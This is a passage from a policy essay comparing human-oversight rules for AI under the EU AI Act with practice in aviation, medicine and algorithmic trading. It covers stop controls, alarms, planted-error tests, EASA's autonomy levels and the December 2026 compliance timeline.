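RTS 6's yearly test is a reasonable minimum, but when the agent is stopped matters as much as how often it is tested. Suppose each payment takes 20 seconds, and for two of those seconds the bank has paid but the accounts are not up to date. A test that stops the agent at a random moment has a one in ten chance of catching that gap, so the company would need 22 tests for a 90 per cent chance of catching it at least once. It would do better to stop the agent deliberately at each step, using a test account, and it should test again after changing the agent or its tools.

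### The case for a crude stop

Someone could object that these requirements for a stop button are too strict. Citigroup's trader couldn't cleanly reverse the mistaken sale in 2022, but cancelling it kept more than 99 per cent of the order from reaching the market. A company that has to design a perfect shutdown first may put off installing any, or its staff may hesitate to use one if they think it will cause problems. An elaborate shutdown may also depend on the software that has gone wrong.

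The objection is right about many emergencies. If a fault does harm at a rate *r*, fixing it without stopping would take a time *t*, and stopping costs *s*, then stopping is worthwhile when

*r* × *t* > *s*

Suppose a fraudster has changed the bank details on the invoices, and every minute the agent sends three payments, worth €6,000 in total, to the wrong accounts. Even if an abrupt stop costs €20,000 in duplicate payments, late fees and staff time, it is cheaper than letting the agent run unless someone can fix the fault within three minutes and 20 seconds. Few people could be confident of that, so staff should stop the agent.

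The formula also shows why the safe state is worth planning. Better records and a ready fallback lower *s*, which makes it easier to stop early on suspicion alone. A company can offer both kinds of stop, one that cuts off the agent's access at once and one that lets it finish the current payment. The law could require the immediate cutoff from the start and allow some time to build the other.

The argument for a crude off switch is much weaker when the system is preventing harm. Switching off an insulin pump at night would protect a patient from an overdose, but it could put the patient in hospital by morning if nobody noticed that the pump was off.

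## What AI oversight laws take from the three fields and what they leave out

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop control that halts them "in a safe state". The company whose agent stopped halfway through a payment run would probably not have to provide one, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. It does list ranking job applicants, but providers of such tools have until December 2027 to comply.

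### Eight safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Aviation | Medicine | Algorithmic trading | AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority | Pilot in command has the final say | Licensed professional decides on treatment | Designated person approves each algorithm; the firm answers for it | Overseers need authority, but nobody needs to have the final say |
| Operator training | Type rating and regular simulator tests | Professional licence, rarely tied to one product | Firm decides what skills its staff need | Required, with no syllabus or exam |
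| Tested response times | US makers must consider realistic pilot response times when they change a design significantly | No general rule | Alerts within five seconds; no limit for the human response | None |
| Alarm design | Alerts must be easy to notice and understand, even several at once | Patient monitors need suitable alarms | Real-time alerts for traders and risk staff | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies; details left to standards |
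| Limits the operator cannot override | Built into some aircraft | Built into some devices | Hard blocks on orders | None specified |
| Independent monitoring | Second pilot | Manufacturer tracks products after sale | Separate risk function watches in real time | Provider tracks products after sale; two-person check for some biometric matches |
| Stop and safe state | Quick disconnect that barely disturbs the flight path | Depends on the device | Kill functionality and a continuity plan, tested yearly | Required; standards or the provider define the safe state |
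| Incident review | Independent investigators | Manufacturer reports and investigates | Yearly self-assessment; regulator can demand records | Provider reports and investigates |

The Act requires overseers to have training, authority and the ability to stop the system. It leaves alarm design and the meaning of a safe state largely to technical standards. It has no rules on how fast an overseer must be able to respond, on limits that bind the overseer, or on outside investigation of failures.

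Even the stated duties are looser than the rules they are modelled on. A pilot has to pass a test, whereas a deployer decides when an overseer has had enough training. In July 2026, lawmakers also weakened the Act's broader duty on AI literacy, which covers everyone who operates AI for a company. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it, without having to "guarantee any specific level" for anyone. The training duty for overseers of high-risk systems did not change.

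Citigroup's list of 711 warnings did, in a sense, enable the trader to detect an anomaly, so a useful standard for alarms would also have to cover how many warnings a person sees, in what order, and whether one click can dismiss them all.

The gap on response times is harder to excuse because Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. Those metrics could include the share of planted errors that overseers catch, or the time they take to catch them, but Article 9 requires neither. An article in The Parliament Magazine, published while the Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight. In an experiment by its author and colleagues, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article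 also proposed keeping a system out of use if it had biases that oversight could not prevent, but lawmakers adopted neither idea. A full trial for every product would be expensive, but a planted-error test would cost much less.

For most listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance before sale. Only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessor. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince a regulator that its aircraft complies.

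The Act's preamble mentions built-in constraints, but only ones that the system cannot override. A hard block in trading also constrains the trader, which is useful because the trader may be the one who makes the mistake, as happened at Citigroup. Article 14 instead gives the overseer power to disregard or reverse the system's output. A provider might limit what the overseer can do as part of its risk management, but it is not specifically required to.

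The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more emphasis on independent monitoring, separating the people responsible for a risk from those who monitor it. According to the European Commission, developers that follow the code must also give both groups enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code applies to the developer of a model, not to the employer or hospital that uses it. Gaube and colleagues outline how a deployer could monitor AI in air traffic control. Experienced supervisors would keep testing the AI and compare its errors across sectors of airspace, engineers would look for root causes, and developers would study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected.

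The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That may be long enough to investigate a faulty hiring decision, but a cancer that software missed may take years to appear, and a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have none left for investigators to examine.

### The position in December 2026

The amendments known as the digital omnibus are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The main dates are now:

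- **2 December 2027:** duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later than planned.
- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other older systems may never have to comply with Article 14. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without complying, unless it significantly changes that design. The amendments do not settle whether retraining a model counts as a significant change, though ESMA suggests it does in trading.

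The European Union justified the delay by citing late standards and member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still a draft when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discussed it in April. Once the Commission officially lists a finished standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A provider can comply without following a listed standard, but it then has to work out what "effectively overseen" means and persuade the authorities that its interpretation is right.

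Commission guidance has so far helped more with identifying high-risk systems than with overseeing them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk came out at the same time as the final text of the omnibus. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and, under the omnibus, the deployer's duties in Article 26, but the omnibus set no deadline for either. Separate guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027.

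In the meantime, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, contracts will largely determine whether a promised human fallback is real. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy software until the supplier shows how clinicians will catch its errors. Such contracts do little for the people affected by automated decisions, such as a job applicant, who has no contract with the company that sold the ranking tool.

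### Where the three fields stand

The Act's general duty does not apply directly to aviation. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation law to make the Commission take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes rules for AI safety components. The omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law, because the original amendment had omitted them. The instruction covers the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Leaving out Article 26 makes little difference, because aviation's own licensing rules require much more training than it does.

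The omnibus also removed machinery, such as factory robots, from the Act's direct duties. The Commission has until August 2028 to add matching requirements to machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards until the new rules are in place, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The instruction for machinery is firmer than the one for aviation, because the new rules must "reflect" the Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection.

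Algorithmic trading is outside Article 14 because it is not on the high-risk list. If a trading system interacts directly with people, they may have to be told that it is AI, but this transparency duty does not require human oversight. The exclusion seems to leave only a small gap, because RTS 6 already requires most of what Article 14 does, often in more detail.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, disagreed over how AI requirements should apply to medical devices. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted by a large majority to apply them through medical device law, an approach much like the one used for aviation (Medical Device Network, 2026). The Council wanted AI law and medical device law to apply side by side, and its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe.

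Under the compromise, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit Article 14 in this way, among other duties. The argument for doing so looks weaker than the argument for cutting duplicate paperwork, because the Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers reduce the risk of user error but doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do.

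The wider reform of medical device law could reopen the question of which law sets the requirements for human oversight. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it makes device rules. Almost the same formula applies to aviation. A manufacturer designing a product for 2028 therefore knows that clinicians must be able to oversee it, but can't be certain which law will determine how.

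### How EASA makes the duty testable

EASA has gone further than most regulators in specifying what evidence a company can produce to show that it meets general principles. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules.

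The framework classifies AI by how much authority a person gives it. The sublevels in this table are EASA's, and the examples about a flight that may have to divert are illustrations.

| Level | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information in the background | Combines weather reports for another system |
| 1A | AI helps a person perceive the situation | Highlights airports within range |
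| 1B | AI helps a person decide | Ranks the airports; the pilot chooses |
| 2A | AI acts towards the person's goal, under oversight | Enters the route to the chosen airport; the pilot can override it |
| 2B | AI and person share a goal and work as a team | Revises the plan with the pilot as the weather changes |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person can step in when alerted | Diverts and lands while someone on the ground is on call |
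| 3B | AI decides and acts with no person involved | Diverts and lands alone |

The evidence EASA asks for depends on the AI system's level and the harm a failure could cause. EASA initially limits how critical the system's function may be, and it does not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, so that the system in the cockpit is the same as the one the pilot trained on.

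The most exact requirements concern the conditions in which the AI is meant to operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must show they have no safety gaps within those conditions. One suggested method is to divide the range of conditions into small cells and check the data and the model's stability in each. If visibility, crosswind and runway slope are each divided into ten ranges, there are 1,000 combinations to cover. With eight such conditions there are 100 million, which is too many for a company to test them all.

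The requirements for people are less exact. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants how they handle alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. These are better questions than whether an override button exists, but there is no set standard for a passing answer, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about the same cockpit.

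In June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. The paper, which is non-binding guidance, extends the framework to Level 3, where the user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the paper proposes two forms of oversight for this level. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14.

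Remote operators rely on alerts to learn of dangerous failures. If a system detects 95 per cent of its dangerous failures and the operator handles 90 per cent of those correctly, together they deal with 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90). Even a perfect operator could not raise that above 95 per cent, because the operator receives no alert about the rest. A company therefore has to test the alerts and the operator together.

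Delegated oversight fits Article 14 less easily, since the Article requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. EASA may have enough freedom to accept it anyway, because aviation rules need only take the Article into account. Qantas Flight 72 also gives a practical reason to accept it, since software that compared the sensor readings more carefully could have reacted in time when the captain could not. But overseeing software can miss the same problems that the system's designers missed, so it matters a great deal whether a separate team built it and whether it uses different data.

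Pilots' representatives reject much of this. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. The dispute is not urgent for airliners, since EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and Level 3B approvals in 2050, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

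### When a person's approval changes the rules

US medical law and EU trading law treat human review differently. Decision-support software can fall outside US device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a trader's approval of an algorithm's order does not release the firm from its duties.

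EASA takes a position between them, suggesting that a software tool aviation organisations use in their work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This resembles the US exemption, but it depends on someone actually doing the check, not just on software designed to allow one.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system for a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment or improves finished human work. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, and must document their reasons and register the system. The omnibus removed the summary of those reasons from the public register, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

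Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who just signs off. Baum and Laux argue that someone who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. A person who watches many decisions and can reverse the bad ones may protect people better than one who approves each one.

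The trading model is the safer default for AI agents. Suppose an agent in a purchasing department proposes 400 actions a day and an employee spends 20 seconds approving each. That takes two hours and 13 minutes, and the employee will probably be skimming by the end. If the company instead lets 360 routine actions go ahead within fixed limits on price, quantity and supplier, the employee can spend three minutes on each of the 40 unusual ones in about two hours. If human approval exempted the agent from the rules, the company would have a reason to keep the employee approving every action, and no duty to set the limits that make the alternative safe.

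The medical model suits agents that only give advice, which a person has time to check and then acts on separately. An agent that finds three suppliers and links to their price lists is close to a search engine, and regulating it like a trading algorithm would be excessive. Its exemption from trading-style rules should end once it can place the order itself, even if a person has to click to approve the order first.

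One objection to the trading model is that it could burden a florist who uses an agent to order ribbon, although a spending cap takes almost no effort to set. A more serious objection is that fixed limits cannot check the content of some actions, so those actions still need a reviewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads Article 14 as requiring the form of oversight to vary from one action to the next, and finds that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents can do this. The omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessor is competent to assess.

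### Other general laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, to provide for human management and supervision, but sets no test of whether that supervision works. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

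California's privacy regulator is more specific about who counts as a human reviewer. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person in significant decisions such as hiring or lending. A business can stay outside the rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. As in US medicine, human review creates an exemption, but California's depends on what the reviewer does. An investigator could check this from how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they changed the result.

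Canada's federal government has had a directive on its own automated decisions since 2019. For those with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision, and experts must review the system before it is used. These requirements test the system more than they test the official who relies on it.

Human oversight is not the main subject of the US proposals of late 2026. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models focuses on whether a model is safe enough to release, so testing would fall to the developer rather than to the clerk or nurse who later uses the model. These tests could still help overseers by finding faults that no user could be expected to notice.

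### Broad or specific wording

Broad wording lets one law cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control. An alert within five seconds is vital when an algorithm is sending orders, but that speed is pointless when an employer has a week to answer an applicant. Exact numbers can also lack evidence, as with the three seconds that US guidance allows pilots of small aircraft to respond to an autopilot fault in cruise. A number in a statute may take years to correct, and companies may design to it even when the task needs something stricter. EASA advises other regulators to share questions and standards of evidence rather than copy one set of rules unchanged.

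The argument for specific wording is that regulators can enforce it. An inspector can check whether an alert arrived within five seconds, but deciding whether people can "effectively" oversee a system takes expert witnesses. A company facing a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover will hire good experts to defend it. Specific rules also help small firms, which can tell what is required without paying lawyers to interpret the law.

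The EU leaves the details of oversight to technical standards. This makes sense for matters such as the layout of a warning screen, but it is less convincing as a way to set how well oversight has to work. That is a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and the engineers and company representatives who write most technical standards have no special right to make it.

Such a rule could instead follow RTS 6, which requires every trading firm to have a throttle but lets the firm choose how many repeats to allow. A general law could require every provider to publish how long an overseer has to act and what share of planted errors typical users catch, without setting either figure. The provider of a hiring tool might report two days and 80 per cent, and the provider of a chemical plant controller ten seconds and 99 per cent. Buyers could then compare rival products, and a regulator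 could ask why one was much worse than the others.

A provider could plant obvious errors and report an excellent score, just as trading firms can choose generous limits. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to plant its own errors.
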